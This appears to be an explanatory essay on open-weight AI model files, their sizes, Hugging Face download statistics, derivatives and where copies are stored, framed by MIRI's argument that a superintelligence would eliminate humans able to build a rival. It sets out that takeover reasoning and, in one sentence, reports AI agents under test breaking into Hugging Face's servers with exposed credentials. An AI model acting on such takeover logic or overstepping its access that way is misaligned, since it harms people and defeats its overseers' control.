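# Stored copies of open-weight AI models as a starting point for rebuilding AI

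## What open weights are and why a stored copy might matter

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that its developer has published as a file for anyone to download. Well-known families include Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, Kimi from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Once downloaded, a model can run on any suitable computer, with or without a network, for as long as somebody keeps a readable copy. By contrast, OpenAI keeps the models behind ChatGPT on servers it controls and answers requests over the internet, so users would lose ChatGPT immediately if OpenAI switched those servers off.

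That durability is relevant to an argument about AI systems that escape human control. If a very capable system with its own aims had reason to prevent competitors, it would also have reason to target old model files, the computers that could run them, or the people who held them, since those people might use the files to build a competitor. How plausible this is depends on what the files contain, how many copies exist, how long they last, and what anyone could build from them.

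### From training to a file

Nearly all current general-purpose models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of simple, connected processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Weights are also called parameters, which is the usual term when giving a model's size, as in "a model of 671 billion parameters".

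Training sets the weights. For a language model, the training software has the network guess the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, measures how far off the guess was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Whatever the model learns about grammar, chemistry or programming is spread across the weights through this process, rather than entered by engineers.

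Developers start with pretraining, which is usually the most expensive stage. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

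All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as the large collection of radiological images that Bengio and colleagues mention. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward the outputs they want. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is right. Post-training changes the weights that pretraining produced. It generally takes less computing power than pretraining, but a great deal of human labour.

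Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. The computer combines them with the user's input to produce an output, so a file used a million times is identical to a fresh download. Using more computing power during inference can still improve the answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers also put a scaffold around a model, meaning software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use. In principle, someone can add both to a stored model without repeating the pretraining.

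### What a developer publishes

To run a model, a computer needs the weights, a description of the network's architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the table that turns text into tokens, and a program to carry out the arithmetic. Open-weight developers normally publish the description and the table with the weights, and the software for running models is free and widely used. Strictly, a copy is a complete, readable set of one model's weights on one storage device. An offline copy is one stored on a device that no network reaches, such as an unplugged disk.

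NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes in its report on models with widely available weights that a developer can publish or withhold weights, code, training data and documentation separately, and can release them in stages or only to selected people. Most open-weight developers publish the weights, some code, a licence, and a document about the model's design and test scores. They rarely publish the training data or the full training method, which would include how they filtered and mixed the data, the order and settings they used in training, and which attempts failed. A few research groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, release nearly everything.

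Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, the company published the weights with a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv. That is more than usually accompanies a model's weights, and it would give someone a good start on training K3 further. Anyone who wanted to repeat the pretraining would still have to assemble the training text.

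The holder of a copy can change the model in many ways without the missing parts. NTIA lists fine-tuning on new data and several changes that need no new data, such as pruning (removing some of the parameters) and merging multiple models into one. A model made from another model's weights in any of these ways is a derivative. Such changes typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expects the gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into the model.

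The developer cannot technically prevent any of this, because it cannot revoke access to weights once it has released them or see what people do with them. Developers do attach licences that set conditions on use. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it used the licence to ask companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2", as Willison notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A court might enforce a condition like that against a large company, but the file runs whether or not the company complies, and NTIA observes that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce.

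### How large the files are

A simple rule gives the approximate size of a model's file:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Many developers work with 16 bits per weight. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, in effect rounding it, which shrinks the file in proportion but reduces the model's quality. The loss is usually slight at 8 bits and grows as the number of bits falls.

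DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek published it at 8 bits per weight, so its weights take up 671 billion × 8 ÷ 8 = 671 billion bytes, or 671 gigabytes (GB). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, its weights take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB). The table shows sizes calculated the same way at three levels of precision and includes a small model for comparison.

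| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.34 TB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The K3 files are somewhat larger than the rule predicts. Willison gives their size on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as 1.56 TB, or nearly 4.5 bits per weight. Quantised files are often larger than predicted because developers keep some sensitive parts of the network at higher precision and have to store the scaling factors that convert the rounded numbers back. This probably explains K3's extra size too.

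Either model fits on an ordinary two-terabyte external hard disk, and a four-terabyte disk holds both. Running K3 is much harder than storing it. To produce answers at a useful speed, K3 needs its weights in fast memory close to the processors. At 1.56 TB, they would nearly fill twenty graphics chips with 80 GB of memory each, leaving almost no room for the computation.

### The argument about a second superintelligence

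The link between these files and human survival comes from a line of reasoning associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both are leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which MIRI defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, the book concludes that nobody really knows how to align such a system with human interests, and that building one with anything like current techniques would be fatal wherever it happened.

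One argument concerns what people could do after the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) exists. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay posted on its website in February 2025, starts from the idea that a system steadily pursuing a goal will treat anything that might interfere as an obstacle. People can interfere by switching the system off or changing its goals. If nothing else, MIRI writes, "we could threaten an ASI by building a second ASI" with different goals. MIRI infers that a superintelligence with an easy way to eliminate all rivals permanently would probably take it.

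Soares is blunter in a post on the forum LessWrong, *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that humanity, having produced one superintelligence, "has the potential to cough up another superintelligence, if left unchecked". People alone might stand no chance against the first system, but the next one they build could be a real problem for it. The AI could make all its infrastructure robust against whatever people produce next or, he adds in a footnote, monitor people closely enough to catch every attempt to build another superintelligence, even as they tried to evade the monitoring. He thinks killing them would be easier than either.

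MIRI gives two other reasons to expect human extinction: people depend on resources that an AI could put to other uses, and an AI's rapidly growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable even if people posed no threat to the AI. The book's conclusion might therefore be right even if the claim about a rival is wrong.

Neither MIRI nor Soares specifies in these passages how people would build the second system. The claim is easiest to accept if the laboratories, chips and engineers are all still in place, and harder to accept if the first AI has already closed the laboratories and wiped their servers. In that case, open weights on a disk in a drawer could serve as a seed, meaning a stored copy that someone uses as the starting point for developing a more capable model. The argument from stored copies has five premises.

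1. Many copies of capable open-weight models exist. Hosting sites report very large numbers of downloads, although a download is not the same thing as a copy that somebody keeps.
2. Nobody, a superintelligence included, can destroy all of them. The contrary state is complete removal, in which no readable copy of a model or of its useful derivatives exists anywhere.
3. A surviving copy saves its holder most of the work of rebuilding AI. The obvious saving is the pretraining, so the premise holds only if pretraining makes up most of what rebuilding would take.
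4. The holder can improve the copy offline, and by enough, without the cloud services, fresh data and outside help that developers now use.
5. The result could threaten a superintelligence, whatever replies are open to the AI in the meantime.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. There could be millions of copies, all on connected machines where an attacker could erase them. A copy could survive on a disk, but finding chips and electricity to use it could prove harder than the pretraining it saves. A team with plenty of hardware could work on its model for years and never get it past the level of a good assistant. Or the team could succeed, but the first AI could have made more progress in the same years.

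The premises also have to be true of the same model. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on a phone, so copies of it may be numerous and hard to find, but it contains far less of the expensive work than K3 does. K3 would be a better starting point for rebuilding AI, but fewer people are likely to have set aside a disk to store it.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true, so a reader can be fairly confident in each premise and still doubt the conclusion. If the first premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each later one has an 80 per cent chance given that those before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent.

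## How many copies download counts represent

The first premise is that many copies of capable open-weight models exist. Most of the public evidence for this is download counts, which Hugging Face publishes for the models on its site and which run into the billions. These counts measure copies poorly because a download event is only a request to a host for a model's files.

### The published totals

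*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 it had counted 942.1 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family and 476.0 million for Meta's Llama. DeepSeek had 128.2 million in January 2026, when it overtook the French company Mistral. The counts exclude models that do not write text, such as embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that search programs can compare them.

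*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which leaves 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds.

In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads for its models alone. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported that they had reached this figure within the past six months. That is far more than the 942.1 million over more than two years, but the two numbers differ in several ways.

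Growth explains part of the gap. Lambert and Brand's family total stops in March, and Qwen added 153.6 million downloads in February alone. They also listed the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of 23 May. The Qwen models on those lists total about 1.32 billion downloads.

The two figures also cover different sites. Alibaba counted downloads across platforms, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026), while Lambert and Brand used only Hugging Face. Hugging Face's report of 14 August recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, excluding those from ModelScope, a Chinese site that also distributes models. That still averages 292 million a month, nearly twice what Lambert and Brand found for February. Hugging Face probably included Qwen models that are not on Lambert and Brand's list.

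Finally, the "six months" may be a mistake. Both eWeek and CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describe the 3 billion as a cumulative total, which fits the other figures more easily. Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for 2026 plus several hundred million from earlier years comes close to 3 billion, leaving a modest remainder for other sites. If the 3 billion covered only six months, the other sites would have had to supply more than a billion downloads in that time.

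The comparison in the headline is also uneven, because it sets Alibaba's figure for all platforms against Hugging Face's figures for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million). On Hugging Face alone, Qwen's count is still nearly five times Google's. Qwen is clearly the most requested family, but the counts don't measure how many copies those requests produced.

### What the counter records

A large model comes as many separate files, so counting every file would turn one download into dozens. Hugging Face therefore counts only requests for a few "query files" chosen for each type of model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the default query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. Every GET request for it, which fetches the file, adds one to the count. So does every HEAD request, which returns only details such as the file's size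 or whether it has changed, without its contents.

The download count therefore rises by one when somebody downloads all 1.56 TB of Kimi K3, but also when a program that already has the weights checks for updates, or when an engineer opens config.json to see how many layers the model has.

Download counts occasionally understate the number of copies. A user who downloads only the weight files, and no query file, adds nothing to the count. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* gives this as the likely reason a developer's models showed no downloads. For models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, every file counts as a download, so someone who clones a repository with ten versions of a model registers ten downloads.

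Many of the requests come from software that runs unattended. Programmers often test their code automatically after every change, on a new virtual machine that has to download everything again because its disk starts empty. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small language model that hardly anyone uses. They therefore also calculated results that count only downloads within a year of a model's creation, arguing that automatic processes obscure real interest after that.

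The extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model with a file of under 100 megabytes. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's August report, it had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is about 85 per second, or enough for one person in five on Earth. The total is about 70 per cent of what Longpre and colleagues counted for 851,000 models over five years, after removing each user's repeat requests within a day. Friedman calculated in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that on 9 July 2026 the model accounted for 9.1 per cent of downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models.

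Public download counts include repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that its standard figures "are not deduplicated by user". AI World notes that some people download a model repeatedly to raise its count. Hugging Face removes some downloads as spam, and the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* records all-time totals that fell from one day to the next, which may result from such corrections. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite, a member of Hugging Face's research group, adds that changing internet addresses and local caches also complicate the counts, and recommends that researchers treat them as noisy.

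Hugging Face sells organisations more detailed data than download counts: anonymised logs of every request for their models, including the type of request, whether it succeeded, and a scrambled code for the user or internet address. Moonshot could use these logs to get a reasonable estimate of how many separate users had downloaded K3's weights. The logs would not show whether any of those users still had the files a month later.

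### Copies the counter misses

A company may download a model once, store it on its own network, and install it on hundreds of servers without contacting Hugging Face again. Lambert and Brand point out that this counts as a single download, and that cloud services also store their own versions for customers. ModelScope and other hosts add copies that Hugging Face cannot count.

Heavy use of a model is weak evidence that many people possess it, because a small number of hosting companies can serve a very large number of users. In December 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. By January 2026 it was producing 27.2 per cent of the open-model text that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies that host models. Its Hugging Face downloads did not rise comparably.

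The argument about stored copies also depends on who has them. A hundred servers in one data centre may hold a hundred copies under the strict definition, but one operator controls them all, and a single fire or intruder could destroy them. Copies on a hundred disks in a hundred houses would be much harder to eliminate. Download counts cannot distinguish these cases. An estimate that counts separate recipients is more useful here than one that counts every machine.

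### Small models and large ones

Most downloads are of models far too small to matter for the argument. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and models above 100 billion for about 1 per cent. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* notes that these shares cover only models whose publishers state a parameter count. An earlier analysis, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, put the share below 1 billion parameters at 92.48 per cent for the publishers it covered.

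Many of these tiny models are embedding models or classifiers, which cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so they could not serve as a useful starting point for rebuilding AI. When Lambert and Brand leave such models out, the distribution shifts towards larger models, but models under 10 billion parameters still account for about three quarters of downloads. The share of larger models may be growing somewhat. theCUBE Research puts models above 70 billion parameters at 3 per cent of downloads in 2026, although the 1 per cent figure is based on a higher size threshold.

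The table shows Lambert and Brand's counts for the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters, as of 23 May 2026. GLM is the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai, and FP8 marks a version stored at 8 bits per weight.

| Model | Downloads on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0 million |
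| Kimi-K2.5 | 11.7 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
| GLM-5-FP8 | 7.9 million |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.2 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 3.9 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8 million |

Together these ten models have about 119 million downloads, while one small Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (2 billion parameters), has 206.8 million. Qwen dominates downloads overall but not among the largest models, where DeepSeek accounts for 47 per cent of downloads.

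DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 do not appear in the May lists, and Kimi K3 came out two months later. According to theCUBE Research, Qwen's roughly 2 billion downloads between January and July were about 55 times Moonshot's total. All of Moonshot's models together therefore had about 37 million downloads, which is an upper limit for K3 in the five days it was available before that period ended.

Downloads of Moonshot's earlier models give a very rough idea of how many K3 might get. Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5 had similar counts after a week, at 90,000 and 100,000, but after 90 days they had 1.1 million and 10.4 million. If K3 falls between the two, it will have roughly one to ten million downloads three months after its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 may well be in a similar range, but this is a guess from comparable models.

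### An estimate for one large model

An estimate of surviving copies needs two more numbers besides the count. One is the share of download events that are distinct full fetches, meaning that a person or organisation who did not have the model before obtains all of its weights. The other is the share of those recipients who keep the files. Then:

copies kept = download events × share that are distinct full fetches × share kept

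Suppose a very large model has 1 million download events, 5 per cent of them are distinct full fetches, and 10 per cent of those recipients keep the weights:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5,000 copies

This is only an illustration. The first number is realistic for a large model, but the two percentages are guesses, and nobody has published a measurement of either.

The formula multiplies three numbers, so making any one of them ten times smaller gives 500 copies, and making it ten times larger gives 50,000. Changing all three in the same direction gives as few as 5 copies or as many as 5 million. The high figure assumes that there are 10 million events, that half of them are full fetches, and that everyone who makes one keeps the files. For K3, that would mean 5 million people or organisations each setting aside most of a two-terabyte disk, which is hard to believe.

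All three numbers have equal weight in the formula, so the one with the widest range of plausible values matters most. The number of download events is the best known, since Hugging Face publishes it. The share of distinct full fetches is probably the most uncertain, because it depends on how much automated traffic a model attracts, which can change suddenly.

According to Lambert and Brand, DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release and 16 million by 23 May, less than three months after that. If all of the extra 15.35 million requests had fetched the whole model, which takes up about 685 GB at 8 bits per weight, they would have moved about 10.5 exabytes, or more than a terabyte every second for the entire period. It is much more likely that an automated system began requesting the configuration file repeatedly, or that the two counts are not quite comparable.

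Suppose that 5 per cent of the first 648,000 requests, or 32,400, were distinct full fetches. If hardly anyone new fetched the model after that, distinct full fetches would have fallen to 0.2 per cent of all requests by 23 May, a twenty-fivefold drop for the same model in a few months. Applying 5 per cent to the later count would have given an estimate of 800,000 recipients instead. Anyone estimating copies from these statistics should therefore distrust a sudden jump and prefer the count from before it.

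The share of recipients who keep the files is also uncertain, and harder to measure, because hosts can't see when users delete them. It may be low for the largest models. Most people who run a trillion-parameter model rent the hardware, and the provider normally wipes the disk when the rental ends. People who own their servers may delete older models to make room for new ones. But Hugging Face's download software leaves files on the disk until the user removes them, and some people deliberately collect models. Ten per cent could be several times too high or too low.

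Even pessimistic percentages imply a good number of copies of the most popular models. If both were ten times lower than in the illustration (0.5 per cent and 1 per cent), DeepSeek-R1's 24.8 million download events would still imply about 1,240 copies, compared with 124,000 at the original percentages. Kimi K2 Thinking, a less popular model, had 1.4 million downloads after 180 days, which imply only 70 copies at the lower percentages and 7,000 at the original ones.

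The formula could give too low a number because it counts each recipient once, however many servers they install the model on, and leaves out people who got the weights from ModelScope or a friend's disk. But it also treats every recipient as independent, although many probably keep their files in the same few companies' data centres. The first premise looks fairly safe for DeepSeek-R1 if "many copies" means at least a thousand separate recipients who still have the weights. For the largest models with modest download counts, the premise depends heavily on guesses.

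### Derivatives as partial copies

Someone who has never downloaded a model from its developer may still have most of it in a derivative. According to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the site hosts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, about 4.7 times the number for Llama, which implies roughly 32,000 for Llama. Google's models have 82,506. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or around 40,000 in all, more than a quarter of the Qwen total. Alibaba claims over 300,000 Qwen derivatives, presumably because it includes other sites.

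These figures depend on labelling. When people upload a derivative to Hugging Face, they can add a tag that names the model they started from. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by this tag, so their count misses any without it. They also found a spike in new derivatives in June 2024 that was mostly spam, even after excluding uploads with five downloads or fewer.

How much of its parent model a derivative preserves depends on how it was made. Changing the file format without reducing precision preserves everything, and moderate quantisation preserves nearly everything. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust every weight slightly, but it keeps most of what the model learned in pretraining. Any of these derivatives could be a starting point for further training. Merged models are harder to classify because they contain none of their parents intact.

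A developer can publish an adapter, a small file of changes that users apply to the original weights, instead of a complete fine-tuned model. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter may be less than a hundredth of the size of the model, and it is useless without the original weights. Lambert and Brand count LoRA adapters as derivatives. If Hugging Face does the same, an unknown and possibly large part of the 151,448 contributes no surviving copies.

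Volunteers do most of the format conversion. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, of which Qwen's own developers published 54. GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on personal computers as well as servers. Lambert and Brand exclude these conversions from their derivative counts because they want to measure new development, and a conversion adds none. Conversions should count when assessing a model's survival, however, because a conversion at reasonable precision is about as close to a true copy as a derivative can be.

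Such conversions can be more popular than the originals. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 16.4 per cent of downloads went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio. DeepSeek's own account received 9.6 per cent and Qwen's 4.6 per cent. The official counts for these families therefore miss many of the people who have the models on their own computers. Those people's copies matter more for rebuilding AI than copies downloaded by automated tests on rented servers.

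Volunteers also convert very large models. By August 2026, there were GGUF versions of models with up to roughly 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3. At 2 bits per weight, K3 would take about 700 GB and fit on a one-terabyte disk. More people could store such a version, but the lost precision would make it a worse starting point for further training.

The 151,448 derivatives are also repositories on one company's servers, and most of them have probably spread very little, since 85.6 per cent of all models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The discussion of complete removal covers whether anyone could trace and remove the copies that did spread.

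A derivative's name can be misleading about which model it preserves. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that R1 produced. A copy therefore preserves Qwen's pretraining and some of R1's behavior, but none of R1's weights.

Copies of different models can also preserve much of the same work, which adds to the number of useful copies. DeepSeek built R1, R1-0528 and V3-0324 on the base model it had pretrained for DeepSeek-V3, so a copy of any of the four preserves most of the same expensive work. Together they have 55.3 million downloads. At the shares used in the illustration, that would make about 276,000 copies, but fewer people would hold them, since anyone keen enough to store one DeepSeek model has probably stored another.

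## Where the copies are kept and how long they last

Suppose, as in the illustration above, that 5,000 people keep the weights of a large model. An attacker working over the internet can reach a copy on a public website at any time, and a copy on a home server while the server is on. The attacker can't reach a disk in a drawer until somebody plugs it in or goes to fetch it. The table lists where people keep models, from easiest to hardest to reach over a network.

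| Place | When a network reaches it | Usual cause of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public hosts such as Hugging Face and ModelScope | Always | The host or the publisher removes the files |
| Caches of cloud and delivery networks | Always | Software clears files that few people request |
| Torrents | While somebody is sharing | The people sharing lose interest |
| Servers in companies and homes | While switched on, often only from the owner's own network | The owner makes room for a newer model |
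| Disconnected machines and shelved drives | Never | The drive fails or the owner throws it away |

The copies in the first rows are also the easiest to count. Nobody counts the copies on disks in drawers, so the evidence is weakest for the copies that matter most to the argument.

### One host and its mirrors

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

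In November 2024, Hugging Face (2024) said it kept users' uploads in a single "bucket", Amazon's term for a container of files, in the us-east-1 region in Virginia. Downloads went through Amazon's delivery network, which caches files at more than 400 locations worldwide. The caches speed up downloads but are poor archives, because such networks discard files that nobody has requested for a while. The company may have changed this arrangement since. *Small Grant*, a funding application to build a competing host, claims that Hugging Face's older and newer storage systems both rely on one Amazon bucket, though the applicant had an obvious interest in stressing this.

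Amazon spreads the contents of a storage bucket over several buildings, so a fire in one of them would probably not destroy any files. But someone with permission to delete a file, or with a stolen password that gives that permission, can delete it from all the buildings at once, and only a separate backup would bring it back. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers using exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws. They were apparently looking for information about their test rather than for the models, but the intrusion makes it harder to treat the central host as safe.

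The host may also get a new owner. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run these models, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. US antitrust officials are looking into the deal, according to the report, partly because it could give Nvidia control over one of the main channels through which people get AI models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's chips. A new owner could not affect copies that people have already downloaded, but it could make new ones harder to get.

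ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is the most important alternative to Hugging Face. Chinese developers commonly publish on both, so their models have a second public copy on a site with a different owner in a different country. Western models are less certain to have such a copy.

A complete mirror of Hugging Face would be expensive. In August 2026 the Allen Institute for AI announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage on the site to nearly two petabytes (Ai2, 2026). That one publisher's storage would fill about a thousand two-terabyte disks. A private collector can realistically save only a few models, and the survival of the rest depends on Hugging Face or on other people who have downloaded them.

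A Hugging Face account called *backups* has re-uploaded 15 models, including the very large DeepSeek-R1-0528. In a note on the account's page, its owner asks Hugging Face not to delete it and argues that it should take up no additional storage, because the site's newer storage system detects data it already has. If that is right, the re-uploads protect against a developer deleting the original page but do not create a second stored copy of the weights.

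### How torrents stay alive

BitTorrent lets people share a file without a central server. A small torrent file lists a fingerprint, a short number computed from the contents, for each piece of the large file. Downloaders send each other the pieces they already have. A seeder has every piece and continues to share. A magnet link is shorter than a torrent file and contains only a fingerprint of the list, which the software uses to find other participants and get the rest from them.

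The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B by torrent in December 2023. NTIA cites it as an example of how weights can spread without a platform, because the protocol is designed to avoid control by any one party. Elon Musk's company xAI released the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1 the same way in March 2024. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) gives the torrent's size as 318.24 GB, about what the size rule predicts at 8 bits per weight.

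Cost is one reason to release a model as a torrent, because the downloaders' own connections can carry much of the traffic. Sending Grok-1 out of Amazon's cloud at a typical price of nine US cents per gigabyte would have cost about $29 per download, or about $286,000 for 10,000 downloads.

A torrent works as long as the people connected to it have every piece of the file between them. They don't need to include a seeder (someone with the whole file), because ten people who each have a different tenth can all complete it. If even one piece is missing, new downloads stall just short of the end until someone with that piece reconnects. Most participants have little reason to stay. Hugging Face (2026) puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks, after which users have usually moved on to something newer.

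Even when nobody is sharing a torrent, thousands of people may still have the file. Any one of them could start sharing it again years later, and the fingerprints would let strangers confirm that nobody had altered it. A busy torrent, on the other hand, may depend on very few people. Early downloaders of Grok-1 noticed many seeders at Amazon addresses with similar configurations and guessed that xAI was running them. If so, the torrent relied partly on one company's machines.

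A magnet link looks the same whether or not anyone still shares the file. xAI's link survives in copies of its download instructions, such as the GitHub page *Grok-1*, but that doesn't show that the torrent still works. Both models are also on Hugging Face, so neither depends on its torrent alone.

Newer projects mix the two methods. Llama.garden offers torrents of Hugging Face models and uses "web seeds", ordinary web servers that supply pieces of a file alongside the people sharing it. Daily News' *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution* reports that each torrent is tied to a specific version of the model on Hugging Face, so users can detect tampering. According to *Torrenting emerges as a legal decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, the web seed is Hugging Face itself. Each torrent therefore has a reliable source as long as Hugging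 Face has the file. If Hugging Face lost it, the torrent would need volunteers who had already downloaded the model and were still sharing it, and an unpopular model might have none.

Sharing also makes a copy easy to find. Anyone who joins a torrent can collect the internet addresses of the people they connect to, so a seeder's copy is safer once the seeder stops sharing it.

### Machines that a scan can find

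The best direct observation of models on other people's machines is *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet to map it. The study searched for Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. A scanner can then list the models it has.

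Over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. Most did not stay visible for long. The scan picked up 36 per cent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 per cent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. Some 5,000 hosts were online 87 per cent of the time on average.

The larger figure probably overstates the number of machines. Internet providers often change the address of a home connection, so one computer can show up as several hosts. Other hosts may be honeypots, which are decoys that security companies set up to study attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 exposed hosts on a single day in September 2025. It then removed every host that offered more than 45 services, since hardly any real user's machine does that, leaving about 10,600.

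SentinelLABS describes no such filter. If half of its hosts were decoys too, about 88,000 addresses would remain. The persistent core could be even more inflated, because decoys normally run all the time, unlike home computers. So around 10,000 is a better guess than 23,000 for the number of real machines exposed at any one moment.

Nearly all of these machines had small models. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. SentinelLABS found that 72 per cent of the quantisations it observed used 4 bits per weight and 19 per cent used 16. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 per cent of hosts. An ordinary gaming computer can run the smaller models in that range at 4 bits.

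Censys also listed the sizes of the models running on the day of its count. About 87 per cent took up 10 GB or less, and only 0.35 per cent took up more than 100 GB. If each of the 10,600 hosts was running one model, about 37 had a model over 100 GB and about seven had one over 500 GB, the size class of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits. These are rough numbers, but the scans support the first premise much better for small models than for the ones that would make a good seed.

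The scans also miss most of the places where a large model is likely to be. They cannot detect a machine running Ollama on its default setting, a server behind a company's firewall, or anything offline. Organisations that serve large models to many users often choose other programs, such as vLLM, which a search for Ollama would miss. The number of large models the scans find is therefore a minimum, probably far below the true number.

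The hosts were spread unevenly over 4,032 separately run networks. By one classification, 56 per cent were on fixed telephone and broadband networks. A broader grouping put 32 per cent with the largest cloud companies and another 32 per cent on telecom and residential networks, and the researchers could not classify about a sixth of the hosts. Virginia, where Hugging Face kept its bucket, accounted for 18 per cent of the American hosts, and Beijing for 30 per cent of the Chinese ones.

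Machines on home and telecom networks had more models on average than other machines but were less often running one. SentinelLABS suggests that their owners accumulate models over time and use them intermittently. This helps copies survive, since an owner who never deletes old files will still have a model years after interest in it has faded.

### Private servers and shelved drives

Organisations often have good reasons to keep a model on their own premises. NTIA mentions healthcare and finance, where a local model means a hospital or bank doesn't have to send confidential records to the developer. In early 2025, Chinese hospitals and government offices began buying servers with DeepSeek models already installed. The expensive servers run the full 671-billion-parameter model, but cheaper ones run small models like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so counting the servers would overstate the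 number of copies of DeepSeek's own weights.

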